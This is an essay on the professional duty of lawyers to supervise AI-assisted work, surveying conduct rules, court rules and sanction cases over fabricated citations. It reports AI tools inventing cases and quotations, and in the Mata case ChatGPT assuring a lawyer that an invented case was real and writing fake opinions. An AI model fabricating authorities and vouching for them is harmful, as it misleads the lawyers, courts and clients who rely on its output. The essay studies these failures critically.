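# Supervising AI work whose errors differ from a human subordinate's

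## The duty to supervise and what it assumes about the delegate

A partner in a law firm receives a thirty-page brief from an associate the evening before it is due in court. The brief is cleanly written and cites about forty earlier decisions. The partner, who will sign it, has about two hours to review it and must decide what to check.

In much professional work, a *supervisor* assigns or reviews the work and answers for it, and a *delegate* does it. Until recently the delegate was nearly always a person, usually a junior one. Now it is often an AI system, or a person who has used one without mentioning it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of how New York's courts and bar associations regulate AI, cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and organization-wide use then reached roughly 40% in 2026.

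The change matters because supervisors rarely check everything. They look where they expect mistakes, and they have learned from supervising people how often a junior errs, on which tasks, how badly, and whether the error shows. An AI system may have a different *error distribution*, meaning that it differs in each of these respects, so a review habit that works well on associates can miss important errors. Law is a convenient field for studying the problem because lawyers' duties to supervise are in writing and courts publish what happens when supervision fails. The *fabricated citation*, a typical AI error, is also easy to confirm afterwards. It refers to a court decision that does not exist, or combines the name of one case with the reference of another.

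### The lawyer's own work and other people's

American lawyers answer to several sets of rules. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, drafts Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only once a state adopts its own version. A lawyer who breaks the state's rules can be reprimanded or lose their license. Courts also have procedural rules, with separate penalties.

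Two of the Model Rules concern the lawyer's own work. Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge and skill reasonably necessary for the matter. Lawyers should also keep up with the benefits and risks of the technology they use, according to New York's commentary on the rule. Rule 3.3 requires candor to the court. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a judge, must correct any material false statement they made earlier, and may not knowingly withhold controlling authority that goes against the client.

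Rule 3.3 uses the word "knowingly", which means actual knowledge in the definitions printed in the New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). A decision-maker may infer that knowledge from the circumstances. On the rule's text, a partner who files an invented case without suspecting anything therefore has a defense, but loses it by doing nothing after someone points out the error.

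Rule 5.1 covers the work of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers the work of the paralegals, secretaries, investigators, student interns and outside contractors whom lawyers use. Minnesota has adopted both in wording close to the ABA's. The Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of a Partner or Supervisory Lawyer* requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. It also requires a lawyer with direct authority over another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. The office's *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* repeats both duties for nonlawyers, whose conduct must be compatible with the lawyer's own obligations.

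For managers, Minnesota's commentary illustrates "reasonable efforts" with policies for detecting conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines, accounting for client money and making sure that inexperienced lawyers are properly supervised. Informal supervision with periodic review is ordinarily enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers, but a large firm may need more. The guidance for individual supervisors is much less detailed, and New York defines "reasonable" almost circularly, as the conduct of a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer. Adequate supervision therefore depends on what careful lawyers do, and they formed their habits by supervising human juniors.

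New York puts some factors in the rule itself. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, the degree of supervision depends on circumstances such as the experience of the person supervised, the amount of work in the matter and the likelihood that ethical problems will arise. *Lawyer's responsibility for conduct of nonlawyers*, in the same code, applies this test to paralegals and other staff. A new delegate on a delicate matter therefore gets closer supervision than an experienced one on a routine matter.

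Practical guidance is similar. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 5.1 Responsibilities of Lawyers Who Have Ownership Interests or Are Managers*, the managing lawyer is "not a guarantor" of subordinates' compliance, but should review all of a supervised lawyer's written work "at least for a while". Practice varies. Lucian Pera, a Memphis partner interviewed for the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, once worked for a lawyer who pulled every case from the library shelves to check associates' work. Pera does not necessarily read every case now, but accepts that "it's my responsibility if I don't." At least one federal court has set a minimum closer to the older practice. In *Hill v. Workday*, an April 2026 decision quoted at length in Berman's *Supervisory Duties vis-à-vis “Hallucinated” Citations*, the court held that a supervising lawyer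 should at minimum read and understand every pleading and check its citations.

### When a supervisor answers for someone else's breach

Under Rule 5.1(c), a supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's breach only if the supervisor ordered the conduct or knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to avoid or limit the damage and failed to act. Rule 5.3(c) applies the same test to supervisors of nonlawyers.

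Suppose one of the forty citations in the associate's brief is to a case that does not exist. If the partner notices and files the brief anyway, the partner answers for the filing and, under Rule 5.1(c), for the associate's breach. If the partner never notices, Rule 5.1(c) does not apply, but the partner may still have broken Rule 5.1(b) by not making reasonable efforts to supervise. According to Minnesota's commentary, a supervisor can breach (b) without breaching (c). When an error goes undetected, then, whether the partner is in breach usually depends on whether the review was good enough.

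Outside these rules and a general ban on breaking the rules through someone else, a lawyer has no disciplinary liability for a colleague's conduct, though a client may still sue under ordinary civil law. Being supervised also does not excuse the associate from their own duties. The profession can therefore discipline both the associate and the supervisor for a bad citation, which gives each a reason to look for it, but it can discipline only the supervisor when an AI system did the drafting.

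### The signature

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 works differently, because it applies to the paper and to whoever presents it (GovInfo, 2022). At least one lawyer must sign every written motion or pleading, and a party without a lawyer signs personally. By presenting the paper to the court, the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, the legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it, and the factual claims have evidence behind them or likely will.

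A signer can be at fault without having known of the problem. The 1983 drafters replaced an older good-faith test with a stricter one of reasonableness, and told judges to avoid hindsight and consider what was reasonable to believe at the time of filing. The relevant factors they listed included how much time the signer had, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, and whether the signer depended on "another member of the bar". The 1993 drafters called the signer's responsibility nondelegable. They also dropped an express statement that signing certifies that the signer has read the paper, reasoning that nobody could meet the other obligations without reading it.

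These notes pull in slightly different directions. Reliance on a colleague counts in the signer's favor, yet the duty cannot pass to the colleague. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit drew the line in 1994, and LexPlug's *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare, Inc*, a case summary, gives the holding: a signer cannot meet the duty by relying solely on another lawyer's investigation. For AI drafting, the interesting part is the phrase "member of the bar". A colleague's work deserves some credit because the colleague has a license and a separate duty to the court. An AI system has neither, so it is hard to see how dependence on one could earn the same credit. (The drafters were not thinking about software in 1983, and a judge could weigh the phrase differently.)

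A sanction may go no further than is needed to deter this lawyer, or others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. The court must ordinarily hold the law firm jointly responsible. If an opponent moves for sanctions, the signer can avoid the motion by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days. This grace period does not apply when the judge raises the matter.

### Applying the rules to AI

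The ABA addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. A formal opinion is advice on how to read the Model Rules and binds nobody directly, but state bars copy it. The opinion creates no separate code for AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, managers must set clear policies on how the firm may use such tools, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff meet their obligations when using them.

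How much to check depends on the tool and the task. The ABA allowed that a tool made for legal practice, or one used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less independent verification, particularly where a lawyer's earlier experience with it gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". For example, if a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts first tests the tool on a smaller set and finds the summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to review the whole set by hand. Williams connects this standard to what automation researchers call *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams thinks no one has the evidence to do that for legal AI.

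The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) criticizes the ABA's wording of this allowance and a Mississippi Bar ethics opinion that repeats it. Vendors update models, redesign interfaces and change safeguards, so good results last week are weak evidence of how a tool will perform this week. The ABA itself called these tools "a rapidly moving target" in the opinion containing the allowance. According to the article, the ABA's contract example leaves out the stakes of the matter, whether the test set was representative, and whether anything in the system had changed between the test and the real run.

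The objection about changing tools is a good one, because an associate who did well in March is the same associate in April, while an AI tool may have changed. The article's main scenario, in which a lawyer trusts a familiar research tool, checks less, and files fake citations, is less fair to the ABA. Elsewhere in Opinion 512, the ABA wrote that lawyers must review AI output, including the analysis and citations, before submitting it to a court, and must correct errors, including omitted controlling authority. A lawyer who checked a court filing less carefully would be ignoring that passage. The remaining disagreement is over work that never reaches a judge, such as contract summaries and internal memos. Even there, the article accepts testing on a subset as support for a first pass if the test is recent and specific to the matter.

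New York has moved from advice to court rules. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added a new Part 161 to the state's court regulations (22 NYCRR Part 161), in force since June 1, 2026. Part 161 contains a statewide policy and a model rule that individual courts may adopt. Under the policy, courts should not forbid lawyers and parties to use AI in preparing papers or require them to disclose it, since their duties are the same either way. Where a court adopts the model rule, anyone who used AI on a paper must carefully review it and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The signature then certifies both that the review took place and that the paper is free of such content.

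The New York State Unified Court System's (2026) June 2 notice announcing the change presents the review duty as if it applied everywhere, but under the text of the order it does not. The difference is probably small in practice, because New York lawyers and parties who sign a paper already certify that, after reasonable inquiry, it is not frivolous. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* reports that the advisory committee behind the proposal also described the rule as extending an existing obligation to AI without adding a new duty.

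New York's model rule is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Rule 11 has the signer certify to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, while the model rule requires an unqualified certification that the paper contains nothing fabricated, with no exception for a tool that has been reliable in the past. But the model rule is also narrow. Williams distinguishes *errors of commission*, mistakes in the work that a reader can check against a source, from *errors of omission*, things missing from the work that nothing on the page points to. A fabricated case is an error of commission. A controlling decision that the AI system never found is an error of omission, and a signer could truthfully make the new certification without it. The older duties of competence and reasonable inquiry have to cover such omissions.

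Elsewhere in the United States, changes to the conduct rules have been modest. Florida has amended its commentary on Rule 5.3. According to the text on the Florida Justice Association's site, a lawyer should consider safeguards when assistants use technologies such as generative AI. That guidance concerns a person using a tool, and Rule 5.3 fits less well when the AI system is itself the delegate. Minnesota's commentary already extends to outside services, including internet storage of client files, and the American Bar Association's title for the rule refers to nonlawyer "assistance" where Minnesota's still refers to "assistants". But storage services do not write legal arguments. New York's definitions, as amended through July 2026, have no entry for AI, and their definition of "person" covers individuals and organizations. That easily includes the company that sells an AI system, but probably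 not the system itself.

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct holds solicitors who supervise others accountable for the work carried out through them and requires them to supervise it effectively. Unlike under Rule 5.1(c), this accountability does not depend on what the supervisor knew. In June 2025, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court in London dealt with false citations in two cases and held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. The judges compared this duty with a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister. The comparison is hard to fault as a statement of who is responsible for the work, but it is a good guide to reviewing that work only to the extent that the AI system resembles a trainee.

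### What light review takes for granted

The partner with two hours will probably look up the five or six citations the argument depends on, read the whole draft for sense, and trust the rest. With a decent associate, that is often a sensible plan. It depends on at least five beliefs about the associate. Some have support in the rules, others appear only in the comments, and the rest are habit. In New York, the comments guide lawyers without adding obligations, because the New York State Bar Association publishes them and the courts have never adopted them.

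The first assumption is that skill carries over from one task to another. A partner who has seen an associate write three good motions expects a good fourth, even on a new subject. New York's rules come close to stating this assumption, because they list the experience of the person supervised as a factor. Minnesota's comment on outside help uses education, experience and reputation in the same way. No rule states that experience predicts performance on the task at hand. Lawyers make that inference themselves, and with people it mostly works, because someone who can analyze a hard precedent can usually also copy its name correctly. Opinion 512 is more careful on this point than the rules for human delegates, because it ties the amount of checking to the specific task as well as the tool.

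Supervising lawyers expect to be able to see effort in a draft. A polished brief used to be evidence that someone had spent days on it and had therefore probably read the cases. This expectation comes purely from practice, and the rules don't mention it. (New York's factor about the "amount of work" concerns the size of the matter, not the care behind a draft.) It was weakening before generative AI arrived. Pera, for example, asks how a partner is to supervise when "you can't walk down the hall" and question people. Leslie Levin, a law professor whom the ABA Journal also interviewed, says that a lawyer generally cannot tell from a brief whether its author used AI. If so, polish is no longer good evidence of the hours spent on a brief, even when the delegate is human.

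A good associate also says when something is shaky. A remark like "I couldn't find anything directly on point for section three" shows the partner where to spend time checking. The nearest thing in the rules is a comment, in the version that the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes publishes, describing some firms where junior lawyers can refer ethical problems in confidence to a senior partner or committee. The comment doesn't cover doubts about research, so the belief that a delegate will voice doubt rests on practice rather than on the rules. Human delegates don't always voice doubt either. Levin observes that some firms expect juniors to "figure it out themselves", and a junior in such a firm may learn to keep quiet.

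The comments also implicitly assume that the delegate learns from correction. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 5.1*, informal supervision and an occasional admonition may be enough for a small firm, which makes sense only if the person admonished does better next time. Arizona's advice to review everything "at least for a while" follows the same logic, because review can taper off as the associate improves and the partner learns what the associate is like. Neither is guaranteed with an AI system. A correction typed into one session may not carry into the next, and the vendor may replace the model before the partner has learned its weaknesses.

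The last belief, that the delegate fears sanctions, is the best supported. Each lawyer in a firm keeps a personal duty to obey the rules, and Rule 11 penalties exist to make people careful. The drafters also considered what to do when the fear is absent. Under the comment to Rule 5.3 in the text from the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, the measures for supervising nonlawyers should take into account that they have no legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. A paralegal can still lose a job, but an AI system has no job or license to lose, so the reason for closer supervision applies to it more strongly. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, similarly recommends that New York litigators treat AI output as unverified work product, pull the original source for every case cited, check the quotations, and document the supervisor's sign-off.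 The partner with forty citations and two hours would have about three minutes for each, and no time left to look for relevant cases that the AI omitted.

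## What courts have treated as failed supervision

Courts now often consider whether two hours is enough to review forty citations, but only after something has gone wrong. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects decisions from around the world in which a party relied on false material from generative AI, usually fabricated citations. On October 10, 2026, it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026).

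Vaquill, a legal data company, also sorted the American entries, attributing 885 to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Only 116 of the 587 are flagged for a professional sanction, and some of the others record only a warning or an order to explain. Among entries that give a dollar figure, the median is $3,000.

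Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves and so had no supervisor. Those that do involve supervision differ in who delegated the work to whom and in how far removed the responsible lawyer was from using the AI tool.

### A lawyer using a chatbot directly

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline, was the first case of this kind to become widely known. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing dismissal. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it without reading any of the cited cases. Charlotin records that at least six of the decisions did not exist, and that they came with invented quotations and citations of other invented cases. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the lawyers told the judge that their firm had no access to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of American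 law, and only partial access to federal cases through another service.

Schwartz tried to check one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. That would be a sensible question to ask an associate, because an associate who has read the case can produce it in a minute, and one who is unsure has good reason to look it up. But ChatGPT had produced the citation itself, and nobody looked the case up anywhere else. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions, Schwartz and LoDuca at first stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

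Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He found bad faith and put a lot of weight on what the lawyers did after the problem surfaced. Although *Mata* is famous, it gives little guidance on how much checking is enough, because neither lawyer had checked anything against an outside source and both then defended the result.

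A California lawyer later tried a more elaborate version of the same check. According to Vaquill's summary of *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), he wrote drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were false, and the appeals court fined him $10,000.

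### Partners who trusted another lawyer

The situation in *Hill v. Workday* is closer to that of the partner with the thirty-page brief. Anthony Hill was suing his former employer, and in July 2025 his lawyers filed their half of a joint letter about a dispute over evidence. Their half cited one case that did not exist and misdescribed another. Katherine Cervantes had drafted and signed it. The signature block included the name of Lenden Webb, who owned the firm and supervised her.

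In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California publicly admonished a lawyer, Cervantes, over a faulty citation she had not checked herself. She testified that she had used CoCounsel, an AI research tool from the publisher of Westlaw, which her firm was trying for the first time. She then told a paralegal to review the citations, and the paralegal missed one. Cervantes suggested a software glitch, and later a copying error, but Magistrate Judge Peter Kang found neither plausible. A typist might transpose one number, but in this citation the party names, docket number, database number, date and court all failed to match each other, which Kang took as a sign of AI. He did not determine where the citation came from and did not think he needed to, because someone should have checked it either way. He also ordered Cervantes to complete four hours of training,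 but gave her some credit for answering the court the same day and for being relatively junior.

In an April 2026 order in *Hill v. Workday* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), Kang recorded that Webb had not read or checked the brief or supervised the use of the tool. Webb explained that he had trained Cervantes and had worked with her for seven years, through trials and arbitrations. He had also read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the program could invent material. Kang fined him $1,001 personally, ordered four hours of training, and made him circulate the order to all the firm's lawyers and paralegals.

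The firm now used citation-checking software and required its staff to read every case the firm cited. Kang credited Webb for these measures but noted "some lingering concern" that Webb had described no procedure for checking citations himself. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) described the case as apparently rare because the judge penalized Webb mainly for failing to oversee someone else.

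In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a case about a hoverboard, Rudwin Ayala of the national injury firm Morgan & Morgan was preparing motions to keep certain evidence from the jury. He uploaded his draft to the firm's own AI platform, MX2.law, and asked it to add federal case law from Wyoming. He was using AI in this way for the first time, and he verified none of the output. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist. Reason's *Sanctions on Lawyers for Filing Motion Containing AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2025) reproduces his requests and much of Judge Kelly Rankin's order.

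The motions also carried the signatures of T. Michael Morgan, who headed Ayala's practice group, and Taly Goody, the local lawyer. Nobody had sent either of them the document. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Morgan (2025) explained under oath why this had not worried him. Ayala was lead counsel, had fifteen years' experience, and had been a partner elsewhere. The firm had found no problems in its regular reviews of him, and no "red flag" had appeared in any of his work. Morgan said he would have required the arguments and citations to be fully verified if he had known that AI was involved.

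That was a reasonable way to treat Ayala, on the assumptions supervisors normally make about people. His record was good evidence about his own research and writing, but no evidence about MX2.law. Ayala had mistakenly thought the platform could research and draft briefs on its own. It was the firm's own product, which can't have helped, since a lawyer may well assume that colleagues have already tested an in-house tool.

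Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. Morgan and Goody paid $1,000 each for signing without the inquiry that Rule 11 requires. In response to Morgan's defense, Rankin wrote, "Blind reliance on another attorney can be an improper delegation of this duty," as quoted on the site Legal AI Governance. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused Morgan permission to appear in another case because of what had happened in Wyoming.

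Other cases have involved delegates whose work the lawyer would normally see less of. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm made an outline with several AI tools, and lawyers at a second firm built it into a brief without checking it. The two firms had to pay $31,100. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practicing before it for six months. Unlicensed law graduates had written their firm's legal arguments, and the lawyers had not checked the citations. The court tied the severity of the suspension to the lawyers' repeated lack of candor about AI, so the penalty was not for failed supervision alone.

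### When the firm had a policy

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, raised the question of how much a firm's written policy counts when a senior lawyer ignores it. The court's order of June 8, 2026 is unusual because both sides had cited invented cases in their filings. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the papers, and a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, sponsored that lawyer's temporary admission and co-signed the papers.

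Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, was a partner in a Texas firm that had adopted a policy in 2025 requiring its lawyers to independently verify the output of its AI research software. Williams did not do so. She had also told the court that the software covered the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. Judge Sharion Aycock found it "particularly egregious" that a partner had disregarded the policy, and treated this as evidence of bad faith. Williams pointed out that the legal propositions in her papers were correct even though the cases were not, but Aycock gave her no credit for that.

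Kathleen Wilson, the opposing lawyer, practiced alone and had no policy. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Judge Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologizing at the hearing, Wilson filed two more papers containing AI fabrications in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Aycock fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500, and barred both from her district for two years.

Williams's policy therefore made her position worse, since it proved that she knew about the risk. An Alabama federal court reasoned similarly in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), where a partner at a large firm used ChatGPT without verifying the results, in breach of the firm's controls. But the court did not sanction the firm. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), an Oklahoma court counted the lack of a policy against the supervising lawyers, who had also failed to read the papers. These rulings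 suggest that a policy may protect the firm that wrote it but does not protect a lawyer who skips the check.

### Signing at the last minute

Local counsel have the weakest position of any supervisor in these cases. They often see a filing late and have little say over the lead lawyer, who may be more experienced, but courts still rely on them. *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in Philadelphia, opens by describing how local lawyers swear to ensure that visiting counsel follow the court's rules. Counsel in that case had submitted at least eight false citations. Kearney ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

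In *Withers*, one local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, discussed the substance of each draft with Wilson but did not check the citations. The other, Mark McClinton, had let Williams attach his signature to earlier papers he had not read, and did not know that the ones in question were being filed. Neither knew that AI was involved. Both accepted responsibility and reported themselves to the Mississippi Bar, and Ridgeway went back through all of her side's filings. Aycock nevertheless fined each of them $1,000 and disqualified them from the case. She did not appear to treat Ridgeway more leniently for having discussed the drafts, presumably because discussing an argument does not reveal that a cited case doesn't exist.

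A Delaware magistrate judge was more lenient in November 2026. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. Local counsel said he had received the filing at the last minute, but still took responsibility for its errors. The late arrival did not excuse his breach, though it probably helped him avoid a sanction. This is hard to reconcile with *Wadsworth*, where two signers had to pay even though they never received the motions.

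| Case | Lawyers who produced the false citations | Lawyers who failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* (2025) | $3,000 fine, removal from the case | $1,000 fine each |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | Public reprimand, disqualification, referral to the state bar | The same for two co-signers |
| *Hill* (2025–26) | Public admonishment, four hours of training | $1,001 fine, admonishment, four hours of training |
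| *Withers* (2026) | $2,500 and $3,500 fines, removal, two-year bar | $1,000 fine each, disqualification |
| Delaware (2026) | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | Breach of the rules, no sanction |

Courts have no settled scale of penalties for failed supervision. The person who failed to check usually receives a lighter penalty than the drafter, but in *Johnson* the penalty was the same, and in *Hill* only the supervisor was fined. Webb had missed a hearing and left one order unanswered. Kang accepted his explanations for both, though the lapses are unlikely to have helped his case for leniency. The supervisor in *Johnson* fared worse. The court remarked that his apology came with an account of "how very little work he personally puts in" to make sure his team's motions were true.

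### Judges' chambers and the English courts

Judges delegate drafting too, mostly to law clerks and interns. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and other errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, both judges confirmed that the mistakes came from AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against the chambers' policy. A clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft an order. Both judges wrote that their chambers had issued the drafts before completing their usual review.

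Rule 11 applies to people who present papers to a court, so it did not apply to either judge, and the parties got a corrected ruling. But the failure was much like Webb's or Morgan's. Someone the supervisor trusted had used a tool the supervisor did not know about, and the normal check did not happen. Wingate's new procedure is stricter than most law firms'. A second person must review every draft, and staff must attach printed copies of all the cases the draft cites.

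In England, the High Court's *Ayinde* ruling of June 2025 covered two cases involving false citations. In the first, a junior barrister had drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council and cited five cases that do not exist. She denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either included false citations deliberately or used AI and then denied it. An earlier judge had ordered both her and the law center instructing her to pay £2,000 each. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research rather than the other way around.

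The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not begin contempt proceedings, although it thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify them. It also went further than most American courts have by raising questions about the people who had trained the barrister, supervised her and allocated her work. It warned that in future cases it would ask whether heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners had taken practical steps to prevent this kind of error.

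### Have courts raised the standard?

The minimum in *Hill*, which includes checking the citations in every pleading, seems to be more than many supervisors do with an associate they trust. If so, many careful lawyers have fallen short of it for years, and courts may now be asking for more than the profession used to do.

The sentence in *Hill* has thinner support than its tone suggests. It follows a reference to California's Rule 5.1, which requires only reasonable efforts. The older California decisions that Kang quoted hold lawyers responsible for their employees' work in general terms. One of them, from 1972, even concedes that a lawyer "cannot be held responsible for every detail of office procedure." The older federal decisions about personal inquiry concern the lawyer who signs, and Cervantes had signed this brief, not Webb. (Rule 11 did not apply anyway, because it exempts disputes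 over evidence-gathering. Kang relied on the court's local rules and its inherent powers.)

Kang extended the signer's responsibility to the supervisor in two ways. He took a 1991 Supreme Court description of what a signer certifies and applied it to any "lawyer whose name appears on a court filing." He also relied on *Mattox*, itself an AI case from October 2025, which had penalized supervisors who neither drafted nor signed but remained counsel of record. The stated minimum did not affect the result in *Hill*, because Webb had not read the brief at all and would have failed a much lower standard.

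Evidence about what supervisors do is anecdotal. Webb, Morgan and McClinton all described trusting a colleague's work without checking it, and Morgan wrote that receiving no copy of the motion was "not out of the ordinary." Lucian Pera, the Memphis partner, does not necessarily read every case either. These accounts are consistent, but three of the four men were explaining themselves to a judge and had good reason to present their habits as normal. Many partners plausibly work this way, but these sources are not enough to estimate how many.

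Several judges and commentators reply that the duty never changed. Rankin wrote in *Wadsworth* that the duty to check sources "remains unchanged" as lawyers move to AI, and Kang wrote that the supervisory duty "is not new." Both *Hill* orders cite a 1988 appeal that upheld sanctions partly for "citing to nonexistent rules of law." Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in 2023 that good senior partners should always review the work they assign to juniors, and that the same responsibility applies to work they assign to an AI system. On this view, partners who skipped the review were always in breach, but the breach rarely came to light before AI because a trusted associate almost never made up a case.

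The reply is convincing for lawyers who sign filings. A federal appeals court held in 1986 that Rule 11 allows no exceptions to the requirement to read a document before filing it, and Morgan, Goody, Ridgeway and McClinton all failed to meet that requirement as it stood then. The reply is less convincing for a supervisor in Webb's position. "Reasonable efforts" means roughly what prudent lawyers do, so if prudent lawyers used to check only a few of a trusted associate's citations, doing so complied with the rule, and it would be odd to call it an undetected breach.

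A better explanation, I think, would be that the same rule now demands more work; the cases at least fit it.

How much checking is reasonable depends on the risk of error. Checking six of a good associate's forty citations was sensible when the other thirty-four almost certainly existed. Checking only six became harder to defend once courts, bar associations and the press had repeatedly warned about cases invented by AI. A federal appeals court held in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk.

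Morgan's declaration fits this account. He would have demanded full verification if he had known that Ayala was using AI, so his light review depended on a mistaken belief about how Ayala worked, and nothing in front of him contradicted it. Ridgeway, McClinton and the second firm in *Lacey* were in the same position. A supervisor who cannot tell which drafts involved AI has to either ask every time and trust the answer, or check every draft as though AI had written it.

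None of these orders decides what happens to a partner who personally checks six of forty citations and misses a fake among the rest. Nearly all the supervisors had checked no citations, so the courts never had to decide how much partial checking is enough. The nearest example is Cervantes, whose paralegal checked the citations and missed one. Kang called her own failure to look at it "fundamental," which suggests that a signer cannot rely on someone else's incomplete check. *Noland* requires the responsible lawyer to personally read and verify every citation, which suggests that this partner would be in breach, though the Delaware ruling suggests that the penalty might be light.

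### What the sanctions record leaves out

A filing reaches Charlotin's database only if it contains something false, someone notices, the court writes about it, and somebody finds the ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the public sees only the lawyers who got caught, and only when a court reported it. Counts of reported cases also differ by source. In early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. State courts hear the great majority of American lawsuits, but about 720 of Charlotin's cases were federal, probably because federal rulings are easier to find.

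The sanctions record also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. A search for an invented case finds nothing, which is more or less enough to prove the error. Someone has to open the real case to expose a false quotation, and read it to expose a misstated holding. The briefs in *United States v. Farris* (2026) contained three invented quotations and misstated two holdings, but every case they cited was real. A federal appeals court that Calvert quotes observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes this form, which is harder to recognize than a fake case. Omissions are harder still to find, because an opponent or judge must already know the missing case or research the point afresh. Their scarcity in the sanctions record is therefore no evidence that AI systems rarely make them.

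The database also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody has counted all the AI-assisted filings. If the 361 American lawyer entries for 2026 came from 100,000 such filings, the rate of reported trouble would be about 0.36%, and if they came from ten million, it would be about 0.0036%. Both totals are invented for illustration. The database gives no basis for comparing tools either, because by Vaquill's count only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name the tool, and nobody knows how many filings each tool helped to produce.

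The number of cases has grown, but the cause is uncertain. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported a rise from 149 cases to 690 in about six months of 2025. It questioned whether better detection explained the rise, since that should also have turned up many older cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair objection to the idea that Charlotin's searches improved, but a weaker one to the idea that judges and opponents now check more citations, because hardly anyone re-examines briefs in closed cases. Wider use of AI, more careless use and closer scrutiny would all raise the count.

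The sanctions record contains the reviews that failed or never took place, and its most serious gap for the study of supervision is the reviews that succeeded. A court has nothing to write about when a partner looks up a citation, finds that the case does not exist and deletes it, or when a partner checks six citations out of forty and all forty happen to be sound. The record therefore cannot show how often a light review of AI-assisted work is good enough.

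## How AI errors differ from human errors, and where they do not

Whether a light review is enough depends on what errors the work contains, and court rulings are a poor guide to that. Researchers have measured errors in AI output directly, and some have measured them in human work from before AI was common. Splitting an error distribution into five properties makes the two easier to compare.

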